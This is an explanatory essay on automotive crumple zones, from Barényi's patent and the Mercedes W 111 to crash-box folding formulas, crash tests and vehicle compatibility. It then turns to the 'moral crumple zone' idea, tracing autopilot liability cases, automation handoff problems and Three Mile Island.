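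The patent thus dealt as much with strengthening the sides of the cabin as with softening the ends of the car. The office's earlier summary, *Kraftfahrzeug, insbesondere zur Beförderung von Personen* (2017), leaves out the sides and says that engineers had previously made cars as rigid as possible. That story is more familiar, but the 2021 version follows the drawings more closely. The application does describe the end cells as absorbing collision forces, in a passage quoted in a 2010 company release that Giannis (2010) reposted as *Mercedes-Benz Classic*. The release misprints the patent number as 845 157. It also says that the term "crumple zone" came later.

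AutoSpeed dates the patent grant to January 1952, while The Auto Channel dates it to 28 August 1952. Both texts come from the company. The patent office's biography, *Béla Barényi* (2004), gives only the year. August seems more likely because The Auto Channel gives an exact day and because a January grant would have come within a year of filing.

Other parts of the company's account need more caution. It credits Barényi with about 2,500 patents, but the European Patent Office's database lists 1,244, of which 595 are German, and the total counts some inventions more than once because he filed in several countries. The Auto Channel's text also calls him the first to discover that a car must absorb kinetic energy by deforming to protect its occupants. But De Haven had worked on the same physics with eggs and falls in the 1930s and 1940s, and Harper wrote in 1953 that the crushing of a car's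 exterior would absorb "tremendous amounts of impact energy" for anyone strapped in. Barényi's distinctive contribution was a plan for distributing strength through a car body, which his employer eventually built.

### The Ponton and the W 111

The Mercedes "Ponton" of 1953 was the first production car to use any of this. It had the platform frame of 1941, whose stiff floor provided part of a safety cell, but AutoSpeed does not describe the car as having deformable ends. Those came with the W 111 series, which Mercedes-Benz (2019) says it showed to the press on 11 August 1959.

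The W 111's longitudinal members, the beams that run from front to back, were straight beneath the cabin and curved at the ends of the car. A curved beam bends much more easily than a straight one when pushed from the end. The engineers also moved the steering gear far back and arranged the engine's accessories to slide past each other in a crash. Solid parts that pile up stop the front end from crushing further, however soft the surrounding metal is.

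The interior had a padded dashboard, recessed door handles, a mirror that came off its bracket when struck, and a steering wheel with a large padded boss and a deformable piece behind it. Daimler-Benz began offering lap belts in 1957, but made belt anchorages standard only in 1961 and introduced diagonal belts in 1962. Many of the first owners therefore had a crumple zone but not the seat belts they needed to benefit fully from it.

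Engineers at Daimler-Benz ran their first crash test, a head-on impact with a solid barrier, on 10 September 1959. The company had shown the finished car a month earlier, so the test cannot have shaped the original body. The engineers had other evidence. Zwischengas' *The beginning of internal security* (2016) describes how they swung a 5 kg wooden ball at the dashboard to imitate a head, drove a sled into a wall, and rolled a car at 80 km/h with a dummy in the driver's seat. The magazine of the German motoring club ADAC reported in November 1960 that the rollover had left the roof, the rear and the passenger compartment almost undamaged. By the standards of the time, a test succeeded if the seats and belts stayed attached.

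Mercedes-Benz writes that the crash tests proved the new body worked. The claim is plausible, since the physics is simple and the layout became standard across the industry. But Mercedes-Benz gives no measurements, so readers can't tell how much safer a W 111 was than a rival car of 1959.

### How a modern front end folds

In a frontal crash, a modern car's bumper beam pushes on two short tubes called crash boxes. These push on two longer tubes, the front rails, which run along either side of the engine bay. Behind the engine, the rails pass the remaining force to the sills, the floor and the windscreen pillars. Engineers call this route a load path. Many cars have other load paths through a second pair of beams above the wheels and through the subframe that carries the engine and suspension.

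These parts also have to carry the forces of ordinary driving for many years without bending. The engine bay is an open box, so designers had stiffened it with diagonal struts running back to the firewall. These worked well on rough roads, but in a crash they pushed the firewall into the cabin. *Reinforcing elements for a motor vehicle body* (Huber, 1971), a Daimler-Benz patent, addresses this problem with struts that transmit force only up to a set limit. Above that limit they buckle or fold at a weak spot, shear a connecting screw, or slip off a bolt through a slot. The limit is low enough that the struts never permanently bend the firewall where they join it, which also makes repairs cheaper.

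Rails can absorb much more energy than struts if they fold properly. A thin-walled tube squeezed from the end can collapse like a concertina, closing one fold before starting the next. Włodzimierz Abramowicz and Norman Jones published a widely used formula in 1984 for the mean force this takes in a square tube:

P = 13.06 × σ × t^(5/3) × b^(1/3)

Here t is the thickness of the wall, b is the width of one side, and σ is the flow stress, the stress at which the metal keeps deforming permanently. The formula comes from setting the work the force does in closing one fold equal to the energy the steel absorbs as it bends along the creases and stretches around the corners. Longer folds need less bending but more stretching per centimetre of crush, so the tube tends to fold at the length that makes the force smallest. Because a closed fold still has some thickness, the formula assumes that the tube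 can shorten by only about 73% of its length.

The table below gives results for a steel tube 80 mm wide with a flow stress of 300 megapascals. The last column is the approximate force needed to start the first fold in a perfectly straight tube, which is the flow stress multiplied by the steel's cross-sectional area.

| Wall thickness | Mean force while folding | Force to start the first fold |
|---|---|---|
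| 1.5 mm | about 33 kN | about 144 kN |
| 2.0 mm | about 54 kN | about 192 kN |
| 3.0 mm | about 105 kN | about 288 kN |

Doubling the tube's wall thickness doubles its weight but more than triples the force, whereas doubling its width roughly doubles the weight and adds only 26% to the force. Steel resists more when it deforms quickly, which might raise the 54 kN to about 70 kN at 50 km/h. Two such rails would supply 140 kN of the 240 kN in the worked example of a 50 km/h crash, and the other load paths would supply the rest. Each rail would need about 0.82 m of foldable length to provide 0.6 m of crush.

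The high force at the start would jolt the occupants and could damage the structure behind the tube, so designers give the tube a small defect where they want the first fold. Huber suggested pressing it flat in places. Another patent, *Crash energy-attenuating means for a vehicle frame construction*, describes a tube that is slightly off-centre near the end that will be hit and at full strength elsewhere. The formula also applies only if the tube folds along its axis. If an angled blow bends it in the middle instead, like a drinking straw, it absorbs far less energy.

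Designers can make the front end crush in stages by varying the wall thickness. A pair of crash boxes with 1.5 mm walls would stop a 1,500 kg car from about 15 km/h in 20 cm. The thicker rails behind them would stay straight, because the boxes fold at a force too low to start a fold in the rails. After a minor collision, a garage can then replace only the crash boxes. Further back, the structure must become stiffer again to protect people's feet. The European Patent Office's *Motor vehicle with longitudinal beams deformable in a crash* (1995) describes main beams divided into sections, with a separate subframe, to keep the footwell from deforming. Barényi kept the middle of the car rigid, but the European Patent Office's *Motor vehicle with a body structure* (1998) describes an additional crush zone between the front and rear seats, which can be set to act only after the ends have absorbed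 some energy.

A crumple zone that collapses in stages still needs length. A German-language article in the Zwischengas archive gives figures for an experimental safety car that Volvo built in the early 1970s. Volvo calculated that belted occupants could survive hitting a wall at 80 km/h only if they had at least 1.5 m in which to stop and their deceleration did not exceed 40 g. The car's front crumple zone was 1.1 m long, so the other 0.4 m had to come from the occupants' movement and the compression of their chests. A steady stop over 1.5 m would need only 17 g, but the 40 g limit allowed for the large peaks of a real crash. Volvo later experimented with a driver's seat on rails that could slide forward 20 cm against shock absorbers, much as a helicopter seat moves downwards in a crash.

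Engineers once had to build and wreck cars to find out how these parts interacted. In 1986 German carmakers and their software suppliers simulated a frontal crash of a complete car structure overnight, which made it practical to change a part and see the result the next day. Mercedes-Benz reported in 2019 that a new model might need up to 15,000 simulated crashes and about 150 real ones.

### How crash tests changed the design

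The United States passed its main vehicle safety law in 1966, and the first federal standards took effect at the start of 1968. One limited the steering column's movement back towards the driver to 127 mm in a 48 km/h barrier crash. According to a German-language article, also in the Zwischengas archive, the Americans who suddenly appeared on the scene in 1965 often hindered passive safety more than they helped it. The article favours European carmakers, who had a head start in the field. No American rule required a crumple zone as such, and the steering-column rule seems unlikely to have hindered anyone, because it set a limit and left designers to choose how to meet it.

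Ratings pushed carmakers further than the minimum standards did. In 1979, the US government began crashing cars into a wall at 56 km/h and publishing the results. The increase from 48 km/h added 36% to the crash energy. Later tests used different obstacles.

| In use since | Test | Speed | What the car hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | US government frontal rating | 56 km/h | A rigid wall, across the full width |
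| 1995 | IIHS moderate overlap | 64 km/h | A deformable barrier, with 40% of the front |
| 2012 | IIHS small overlap | 64 km/h | A rigid barrier, with 25% of the front |
| 2020 | Euro NCAP moving barrier | 50 km/h each | A 1,400 kg trolley with a deformable face, with 50% of the front |

A flat wall loads both rails at once, but *Safety Performance of Passenger Cars Designed to Accommodate Frontal impacts* (1989), a Daimler-Benz paper, reported that most real frontal crashes involved only part of the front. The company had developed an offset test in 1973, according to Jalopnik's *Mercedes Set A New Safety Benchmark In 1959, And Now It's Everywhere*. In the worked example, the car stops from 50 km/h in 0.6 m. If only one side of the front end hits the obstacle and resists with half the force, the car needs 1.2 m. Designers responded by adding strong cross-members that carry some of the load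 to the other side and by making cabins stiffer.

By 2012 most new cars did well in the moderate-overlap test, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS then moved the barrier outwards, so that it missed the main rails and struck the wheel. Of the first eleven cars tested, all midsize luxury models, only three earned a rating of good or acceptable. Four were rated poor, including the Mercedes C-Class.

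Carmakers strengthened the door pillars and sills, lengthened the bumper beams, and added structures beside the rails that catch the barrier or push the car sideways off it. Some did this only on the driver's side, the side IIHS tested. In 2016 IIHS tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. It began publishing passenger-side ratings the following year. Evidently carmakers could solve the problem once someone measured it. A good rating was reliable evidence about the kind of crash tested but rather weak evidence about others.

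### The Bel Air, the Malibu and the number of lives saved

For its fiftieth anniversary in 2009, IIHS crashed a 1959 Chevrolet Bel Air into a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu. Each car was travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h), and the driver's sides of their fronts overlapped. The Malibu's cabin kept its shape, and the forces on its dummy suggested at most a minor leg injury. The Bel Air's cabin collapsed around the dummy. The steering wheel moved back and up into the dummy, the driver's door opened, and the front seat tore partly loose from the floor.

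The Bel Air had a weak cabin and the Malibu a very strong one, although people often cite the crash as a rigid old car losing to a soft new one. The crash also doesn't isolate the effect of the structure, because the Malibu had belts and airbags and the Bel Air had neither. Harper had recorded similar door and seat failures. Of the 231 people killed or injured in the collisions he studied, 56 had gone through a door that came open and 41 had been in a seat that failed. He estimated that belts would have protected 137 of the 231, but these were serious crashes submitted for special investigation and not a fair sample.

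Charles Kahane's 2015 count for NHTSA is the most complete one of lives saved by vehicle safety technologies. He estimated that they saved about 613,500 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for about 330,000 of these, energy-absorbing steering assemblies for about 80,000 and frontal airbags for about 43,000. The count has no entry for crumple zones. Researchers can compare deaths in cars built just before and just after a carmaker added airbags, but they can seldom do the same for front structures, which changed a little with each new model.

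An earlier study by Kahane, from 1994, comes closer to isolating the effect of the car's structure. It covered head-on collisions between cars in which both drivers wore belts, and adjusted for the cars' weights. Drivers of cars that did well in the government's 56 km/h crash test were roughly 20 to 25% less likely to die than drivers of cars that did poorly. Few of the cars had airbags, but the test results also depend on the quality of the belts and the steering column, so only part of the difference is due to better crushing. The study is still the best available indication that crush structure matters a good deal for people who already wear belts.

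In 1984 West Germany introduced a 40-mark fine for not wearing a seat belt. According to TÜV Nord, belt use rose from 60% to 90% within months, and road deaths fell from 10,199 in 1984 to 8,400 in 1985. Only a small share of cars can have been replaced in that time, so the fall gives a sense of how much belts can do without any change to the cars. Annual deaths in Germany fell from 19,193 in 1970 to 2,759 in 2024, but speed limits, lower alcohol limits, child seats and better emergency medicine all contributed, so the total doesn't show the effect of crumple zones.

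### When a heavy vehicle hits a light one

A car's mass does not affect its change in velocity when it hits a fixed wall, but it does when the car hits another vehicle. In a head-on collision, the two vehicles push on each other with equal force, so the lighter one's velocity changes more. If a 1,500 kg car and a 3,000 kg truck meet at 50 km/h each and lock together, they move at about 17 km/h in the truck's direction after the impact. The car's velocity has changed by 67 km/h and the truck's by 33 km/h.

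Stiffness makes this worse. The car in the worked example has 0.6 m of crushable front that resists with 240 kN. For the truck to do equally well against a wall with the same crush length, its front must resist with 480 kN, because it has twice the energy to absorb. When the two vehicles collide, they must together absorb about 386 kJ. The car's front folds at half the force needed to fold the truck's, so the truck's front does not fold until the car's is fully crushed. Crushing the car's front absorbs 145 kJ and leaves 241 kJ still to be absorbed.

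The next stage depends on the car's safety cell. If the cell can withstand 480 kN, the truck's front now crushes by about 0.5 m. The car decelerates at about 33 g during this stage and the truck at half that. This is hard on the car's occupants, but they keep their survival space. If instead the cell gives way at 400 kN, the truck's front stays intact and the cabin collapses by about 0.6 m. A strong cell therefore lets a small car's occupants benefit from the other vehicle's crumple zone.

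Engineers call how well two vehicles share a collision in this way "crash compatibility". It also depends on the height of their rails. The rails of older SUVs and pickups were often higher than those of cars, so they rode over the car's rails and struck the softer parts above. In 2003 carmakers agreed to align the front structures of light trucks sold in the United States with those of cars by 2009, either by lowering the rails or by adding a second structure beneath them. Volvo's XC60, for example, has a lower cross-member at the height of an ordinary car's beam.

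IIHS found that late-model SUVs were 132% more likely than cars to kill the driver of a car they hit in 1989 to 1992, but only 28% more likely in 2013 to 2016. Stronger cars probably account for some of the improvement. Pickups were still about two and a half times as likely as cars to kill the other driver, which suggests that weight remains a problem even when the rails line up. Euro NCAP's moving-barrier test is meant to encourage carmakers to consider the other vehicle. Technicians measure the dent the car leaves in the trolley, and the car loses points if the dent is deep or uneven.

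### The Cybertruck

Tesla began delivering the Cybertruck, an electric pickup with flat panels of thick stainless steel, in late 2023. When the company showed footage of a crash test, many viewers thought the front barely crumpled, and critics said the truck had no crumple zone. Jalopnik, without citing test results, uses the Cybertruck as its example of a modern vehicle built without one and adds that most experts would call such a design unsafe.

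The crash-test results do not fit the claim. The US government gave the Cybertruck five stars overall in early 2025. The government's frontal test is the 56 km/h crash into a rigid wall. A vehicle that crushed by only 0.1 m in that test could not earn a good rating, because it would decelerate at a mean of about 125 g, around twice the 60 g threshold for a dummy's chest. In late 2025 IIHS gave its highest award, Top Safety Pick+, to Cybertrucks built after April of that year. The award does not cover earlier trucks, which were built before Tesla changed the structure under the front of the truck and the driver's footwell to improve protection in the overlap tests.

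Viewers were looking at the outer panels, but the parts underneath carry most of the load in a frontal crash. According to Tesla, a large metal casting at the front absorbs energy by breaking up progressively, where a conventional steel rail would fold. The truck also has no engine in front, so more of the length ahead of the cabin can crush. People made the opposite mistake about the Bel Air, because its heavy bumper and long bonnet looked protective but its cabin was weak.

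The critics have a better case about the danger to other road users. A Cybertruck weighs about 3,000 kg, as much as the truck in the example above, so it needs a stiff front to do well against a wall. The government and IIHS frontal tests don't measure what that front would do to a lighter car. The government compares frontal ratings only between vehicles of similar weight, so if a five-star heavy truck hit a five-star small car, their occupants would not necessarily fare equally well. The shape and stiffness of the outer panels also directly affect how badly a pedestrian is hurt. The European Union has made carmakers responsible for pedestrian protection since 2005, and Tesla does not sell the Cybertruck there.

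## How pilots stayed responsible as autopilots took over, 1913 to 2016

The term "moral crumple zone" grew out of research into autopilots. In the mid-2010s many commentators expected driverless cars to cause a legal crisis because courts would have no person to hold responsible, only a computer. Elish and Tim Hwang compared this prediction with the history of aviation, where people and machines had shared control for a century, in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), a working paper for the New York research institute Data & Society. They reviewed press reports, lawsuits, regulations and accident investigations, and found that pilots and airlines had kept most of the responsibility for flying while automation took over most of the work.

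### From Sperry's stabiliser to "the Brain"

The American inventor Lawrence Sperry's automatic pilot made its first successful flight in New York in 1913. It used a gyroscope, which keeps its orientation while the aircraft tilts around it. When the aircraft tilted, an electric motor pulled the cables that moved the control surfaces to level it. The device controlled only two of the aircraft's three axes, so the pilot still had to control the third.

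The New York Times called the stabiliser "long-sought" in 1914, and a 1916 headline said that a similar device "makes airships foolproof". Flying was then so dangerous that most people regarded it as a hobby for daredevils, and legislators saw little need to protect them. "If a man wants to kill himself, let him do it," one New York politician said of an early proposal to regulate aviation. As late as 1938 a judge called flying "ultra-hazardous" because nobody could completely control even the best aircraft.

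The aviation industry lobbied for regulation, hoping it would reassure the public. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the US government the job of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. Passenger traffic grew from about 560 million passenger-miles in 1938 to 13 billion in 1952. Airlines put their crews in military-style uniforms and borrowed the title of captain from ships so that passengers would see pilots as careful professionals.

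Journalists in the 1940s described aircraft that hardly needed pilots. A Chicago reporter wrote in 1946 that a new autopilot had almost removed "the human element" and left the pilot with only the equipment to monitor. In 1947 a US military transport, a Douglas C-54, flew from Newfoundland to England under automatic control from start to finish. Its equipment followed a programme on punched cards, picked up radio signals from a Coast Guard ship and then a station in England, and landed the aircraft on a radio beam. Time magazine reported that the crew called the equipment "the Brain" and spent much of the flight playing cards and reading.

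The crew also checked the course and watched the instruments, and engineers had set up every stage of the flight before take-off. People therefore still controlled the aircraft, but some of them had done so in advance and from the ground. Elish and Hwang build their argument about designers on this fact.

### Autopilots in court

Lawsuits about autopilots began in the 1950s. Passengers mostly sued the airline, even when they suspected the autopilot was at fault. If responsibility had shifted along with control of the aircraft, the companies that designed autopilots would have become the usual defendants.

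Marion Nelson was on an American Airlines flight from Los Angeles in March 1961 when the aircraft lurched and threw her about. According to the court's opinion, published by Justia, the pilot had levelled off near 27,000 feet and had just switched on the autopilot's altitude hold, which adjusts the tail to keep the aircraft at a chosen height. The crew disconnected the autopilot and flew on normally. Mechanics had replaced an autopilot component the day before because of trouble with the altitude hold.

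The trial court found that the airline had taken due care. (The trial had no jury, though Elish and Hwang write that a jury decided this.) A California appeal court reversed the decision in 1968, holding that the airline had to prove that the accident had an unknown and unpreventable cause. The court in effect presumed that the airline was negligent and let it try to prove otherwise. Elish and Hwang call this strict liability, but under strict liability such proof would not have helped the airline. The presumption seems fair, since a passenger cannot find out what the mechanics did.

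Pilots could also be at fault for leaving an autopilot off. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed while landing in the turbulent wake of a large jet, and the plaintiff blamed air traffic controllers for bad instructions. The court found that the autopilot would have corrected for the turbulence, and that the pilot had caused the crash by not using it and by misusing other instruments. In 1981 another court ruled similarly on a pilot who flew into cloud without the autopilot and went into a spiral. Both courts trusted the autopilot a good deal, but they were choosing between a pilot and a controller, so the rulings don't show who would have been liable if the autopilot had failed.

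Elish and Hwang's main example of a manufacturer escaping liability is a case about an Allegheny Airlines flight that hit a mountain near Williamsport, Pennsylvania, in December 1959, killing everyone aboard except one passenger. In their account, the crew accidentally turned off the autopilot with an unguarded switch, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's ruling in *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta Corporation* (1962) is about a compass.

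A gyroscope held the compass's sensor level, and pressing a button reset the gyroscope. If someone pressed the button while the aircraft was banking, the compass would give false headings for a while. The plaintiffs, who sued over the deaths of the four crew members, argued that this had happened on the approach to Williamsport. They said that Bendix, which designed the compass, should have put a guard, such as a metal collar, around the button.

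The judge assumed the accident had happened this way and still ruled for Bendix without a trial. Bendix had not made the switch. An unknown builder had apparently adapted a design in the company's manual, which warned that people might press the button by accident and recommended installing it where they were unlikely to. Two other negligent acts had therefore followed any negligence by Bendix, building the switch without a guard and pressing it, and under Pennsylvania law these relieved Bendix of liability. The judge also thought an unguarded button was no more unreasonable than an unguarded door handle in a car. He added that the design included a guard of a kind, a lamp that lit up for 5 to 15 seconds after anyone pressed the button.

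*Goldsmith* is therefore poor evidence about autopilots, but it illustrates how the law could favour designers over operators. The judge treated an accidental press of the button as negligence that relieved the designer of responsibility for the crash, whereas an engineer would more likely see it as a reason to fit a guard. The plaintiffs had a weak case anyway, because they could not prove that anyone had pressed the button.

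Manufacturers sometimes lost in court. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp.*, a federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict against the aircraft's maker because there was enough evidence that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned when it should have disengaged. Plaintiffs seldom have such evidence, because a crash destroys most of it and electronic faults are harder to prove than mechanical ones. Two experts in aviation law told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs very rarely win against autopilot manufacturers.

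These cases suggest that courts applied the existing law of negligence and defective products to autopilots without much difficulty, and that autopilot manufacturers seldom paid. But Elish and Hwang discuss only a handful of rulings and do not count how often each party won. Such a count would also leave out settlements, which produce no ruling.

Drivers had even less success blaming their machines. Milton Packin, stopped for speeding in New Jersey in 1969, argued that the cruise control had been driving. The court ruled that a motorist who hands a task to an automatic device is still driving. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes*, an essay from the summer of 2015, accepts this result because Packin was the one who decided to turn the device on and set its speed. Another driver, Keith Baker, had a better excuse because he claimed his cruise control was defective, but he lost too.

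### The pilot's final authority

Under US federal aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft.

The rule is sensible because someone has to decide when the captain, the airline and a controller disagree, and there may be no time to argue. The same section lets the pilot break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires. The pilot therefore has power as well as responsibility, as most people would want from a fair rule.

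An autopilot upsets the balance between a pilot's authority and responsibility. Because the pilot can switch it on or off, the pilot is responsible for using it, not using it, using it wrongly, and acting on false information from it. In the last case, that authority may help the pilot very little.

Elish and Hwang write that courts have consistently treated the pilot's authority as deciding who is liable. Their examples suggest a weaker pattern, since the appeal court ruled against American Airlines and Piper lost its case. When a court finds an airline pilot at fault, the airline usually has to pay. The pilot may lose a career or reputation, so the rule probably affects who is blamed more than who pays.

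A second set of rules deals with autopilots directly. Under the certification rules for smaller aircraft, a pilot must be able to disconnect the autopilot quickly or overpower it. Under guidance the FAA issued in 2011, the aircraft must remain safe during a climb, cruise or descent if the pilot waits three seconds after recognising a malfunction before starting to correct it. The allowance is one second during an approach or other manoeuvring. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies behind these figures. The delay is also counted only from the moment the pilot recognises the malfunction, and recognising it may be the hardest part for someone who has been watching a machine work properly for hours.

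### The ironies of automation

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate, which are likely to include the most difficult ones. They also ask people to check that the machine is working properly, although they installed it because it does the job better than people can.

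Monitoring is difficult because even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, according to research Bainbridge cited. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites later research that found pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, although designers had hoped automation would free pilots to think about more important decisions.

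Pilots' skills also fade without practice, and the problem gets worse as autopilots improve. Suppose an autopilot unexpectedly hands back control once every 4,000 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year will face this about once every five years. If engineers make the autopilot ten times as reliable, the interval becomes 50 years, longer than a career. There are then a tenth as many emergencies, but most pilots who face one will never have handled one outside a simulator. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

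The handoff problem is that a pilot who has only been monitoring must work out much of what a pilot flying by hand already knows, including the aircraft's speed and height and how it has been responding. The monitoring pilot must do this after the alarm sounds, while also starting to fly. If the autopilot disconnected because an instrument failed, some of the information is wrong. A pilot can grab the controls within three seconds but often can't understand the situation that quickly.

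Elish and Hwang accept that automation has made flying much safer, but they complain that engineers and regulators trust the machine more than the pilot until something goes wrong, and then expect the pilot to do better than the machine. If it is unfair to blame people fully for failing in unrealistic duties, then a rule that makes the pilot responsible for every handoff will sometimes be unfair. How often it is unfair depends on how much time and information pilots have.

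### Lederer's objection to "pilot error"

Accident statistics can make pilots look worse than they are. Grossman (2016), in *Humans all the way down*, points out that people usually take over the most complex crises, after the machines have failed. Suppose an autopilot copes with 990 difficult situations out of 1,000 and hands the other ten to pilots, who save the aircraft in eight and crash in two. If investigators attributed both crashes to pilot error, pilots would appear to cause every accident, even though they had prevented eight others.

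This may partly explain why crew error remained the most common official cause of accidents as cockpits became more automated. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, named it as the cause of most US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, when automation increased and flying became safer. The board's 1994 study of these accidents acknowledged that other human, mechanical and environmental factors were typically involved too.

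Blaming the pilot was a much older habit. When both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after take-off in 1934, federal investigators gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to try the right fuel tank. They also reported that the fuel gauge had not worked properly. With a working gauge, the pilot might well have chosen the right tank. The investigators also reported that the airline's supervisors had put the aircraft into service without finding out how much fuel it used.

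In a 1974 article for the magazine *Air Line Pilot*, Jerome Lederer, who had run the Flight Safety Foundation for many years, argued against classifying accidents as "pilot error" because the term did not explain why they had happened. He wanted investigators to record what had led to the error. His categories included the design of the aircraft, ignorance, deliberate departures from good practice, the environment, and psychological or social causes.

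Every category in Lederer's scheme still involves a mistake by the pilot, and one covers deliberate bad practice, so the scheme does not excuse pilots. It is useful because different categories call for different remedies. Under it, the Electra crash would be partly an error induced by design, and the remedy would be a better gauge. Calling the crash pilot error suggests only that the airline should find a better pilot. De Haven had also wanted investigators to look beyond the pilot's mistake.

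Elish and Hwang suggest that the older label survived because it suited the airlines and manufacturers, which had more power than the crew, and because people tend to overestimate machines and underestimate human abilities. Both reasons are plausible, but Elish and Hwang did not set out to test either.

### What Elish and Hwang concluded

Their first conclusion was that driverless cars were unlikely to cause a legal crisis. Courts and regulators had absorbed autopilots and cruise control into existing law, and would probably do the same with driverless cars. Liability would then tend to fall on the person overseeing the car, even while companies advertised it as self-driving.

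Elish and Hwang found this prospect troubling. A pilot has years of training, while a car's owner may have none and may know little about the system beyond its marketing. The manufacturer has the data on how the system performs and can change its design most cheaply. They also argued that a fairer division of liability would help the industry by building public trust, reducing the risk of harsh laws after a widely reported accident, and avoiding different rules in every state.

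They did not want courts to hold software itself responsible, because they saw a computer as acting as an extension of the engineers and designers who made it. In their view, a human is always acting, though often at a distance. They wanted the law to look for the whole network of people behind a machine's behaviour and make designers more accountable.

In legal terms, they proposed strict liability for manufacturers when a system works exactly as designed but behaves in a way its user would not expect. Existing law might find no defect in such a system and leave the user liable. Manufacturers could avoid strict liability by closing the gap between what they knew and what users knew. Three principles would guide the legislation:

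- Manufacturers must disclose how the system and its user share decisions.
- Users must be able to understand this well enough to intervene effectively, and must have adequate guidance and controls if the system fails.
- The law must recognise the special skills that operating such a system takes, for example through an extra tier of driving licence.

The first principle would not achieve much by itself. Bendix had disclosed the danger of its button in a manual, which helped it win. The second is more demanding, because the user must be able to act on the information. The third could work against the paper's aim, since a court might hold a specially licensed driver to a higher standard and assign them more of the blame. Training helps people take over, but it can't give them more time than the system allows.

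### The first uses of the two terms

Elish and Hwang first released the working paper on 24 February 2015, and the second version is dated 18 May 2015. The paper calls the operator a "liability sponge", who absorbs liability for actions that were spread throughout the system. They put the phrase in quotation marks but cite no source, so it is unclear whether they coined it. The surviving text of the second version cites a web page consulted in 2017, so the phrase may not have been there in May 2015.

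The term "moral crumple zones" was in use by that summer. The Quartz essay uses it alongside "liability sponges", and this appears to be its first published use. The term does not occur in the working paper. The essay's main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control.

Elish then developed the idea in a paper for We Robot, an annual conference on robots and the law. The acknowledgements in her 2019 article date the presentation to 2015, but this is almost certainly a mistake. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* (2016), posted that February, announces the talk for 1 April. Grossman's report on the conference also dates from April 2016, and the research archive SSRN received Elish (2016), *Moral Crumple Zones*, on 3 April of that year.

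According to an announcement from the University of Miami School of Law, the conference paper drew its historical cases from aviation, nuclear energy and "automated warfare". The announcement does not identify the military case, and Elish left it out of the 2019 article.

She also changed the definition. In the Quartz essay and the conference abstract, the human may become, "accidentally or intentionally", a component of the system that "is intended to bear the brunt" of moral and legal penalties. This wording is hard to make sense of, because nobody can accidentally become something that a designer intended. In 2019 she wrote that the component "bears the brunt", and she replaced "penalties" with "responsibilities".

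The later wording is easier to support because it requires evidence only that an operator with limited control took the blame. The earlier wording also requires evidence of what someone intended. The Quartz essay argues that designers have an incentive to give drivers just enough control for courts to find the drivers at fault. That incentive may well exist, but none of the aviation cases shows a manufacturer acting on it.

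## Elish's 2019 account of the moral crumple zone

Elish's 2019 article defines the moral crumple zone by three features: the operator has limited control, the operator is wrongly blamed, and the technology keeps its good reputation. The third follows from the second, because once everyone has blamed the operator, they have little reason to look for faults elsewhere.

A moral crumple zone differs from ordinary scapegoating because it also protects the technology's reputation. A manager who blames a clerk for a lost file makes the clerk a scapegoat but does not protect the reputation of any technology. Elish describes systems whose structure directs blame towards the nearest human, whether or not anyone intends it. She agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since nobody can hold a machine to account in the same way, but she objects that "human error" generally means the operator's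 error, although designers are human too.

The claim that people put responsibility in the wrong place is the hardest part of Elish's account to establish. Establishing it requires some idea of how much blame the operator deserved, which Elish offers no way to measure. People may blame an operator who did nothing wrong, or they may blame one who made a serious mistake and overlook the managers and designers who made that mistake likely. Both of Elish's main cases are of the second kind, and she accepts that the operators in both made errors that mattered.

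She also limits the claim to public perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside, which is slightly awkward because her definition mentions "moral and legal responsibilities". She connects the two by suggesting that perceptions may influence formal decisions through press coverage and official accident reports, and that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A court that clears an operator therefore doesn't refute her account of what the public thought, though it does count against the suggestion that courts will follow the public.

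### Three Mile Island

The second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been in commercial operation for three months when part of its core melted on 28 March 1979. Water in one loop of pipes carried heat from the core to a second loop, where the heat turned water into steam that drove a turbine. If either loop stopped carrying heat away, the core could overheat.

At about 4 am, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow in the second loop. The reactor and turbine shut down automatically, as the designers had intended, and emergency pumps started. But someone had left valves on the emergency pipes closed after a test two days earlier, so the water could not get through. Meanwhile, a relief valve on the reactor's own loop had opened to release pressure and jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. The control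 panel's light for this valve showed only whether the valve's opening mechanism had power. When the power went off, the light went out, as if the valve had closed.

No instrument showed the operators directly how much water was left around the core. They had to infer it from the level in a separate tank that regulated the pressure, and that tank stayed full. They concluded that the system had too much water, overrode the automatic controls and shut off emergency pumps that were still supplying water. This was the wrong response, although it would have made sense in the situation they thought they were in. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted. No deaths have been directly linked to the accident.

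Elish asks who else influenced the outcome. Filters in the clogged section had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to deal with them. Workers tested valves using a procedure that cut corners to save the managers time and money. An official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) thought the whole industry neglected its valves.

In a 1984 book, the sociologist Charles Perrow used Three Mile Island as the model for what he called a "normal accident". He meant that such accidents are built into certain systems, not that they are frequent. In these systems, the parts affect one another in ways nobody has foreseen, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Engineers can study each failure on its own but not every combination, because a plant with 1,000 parts that can fail has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures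 and about 166 million possible sets of three.

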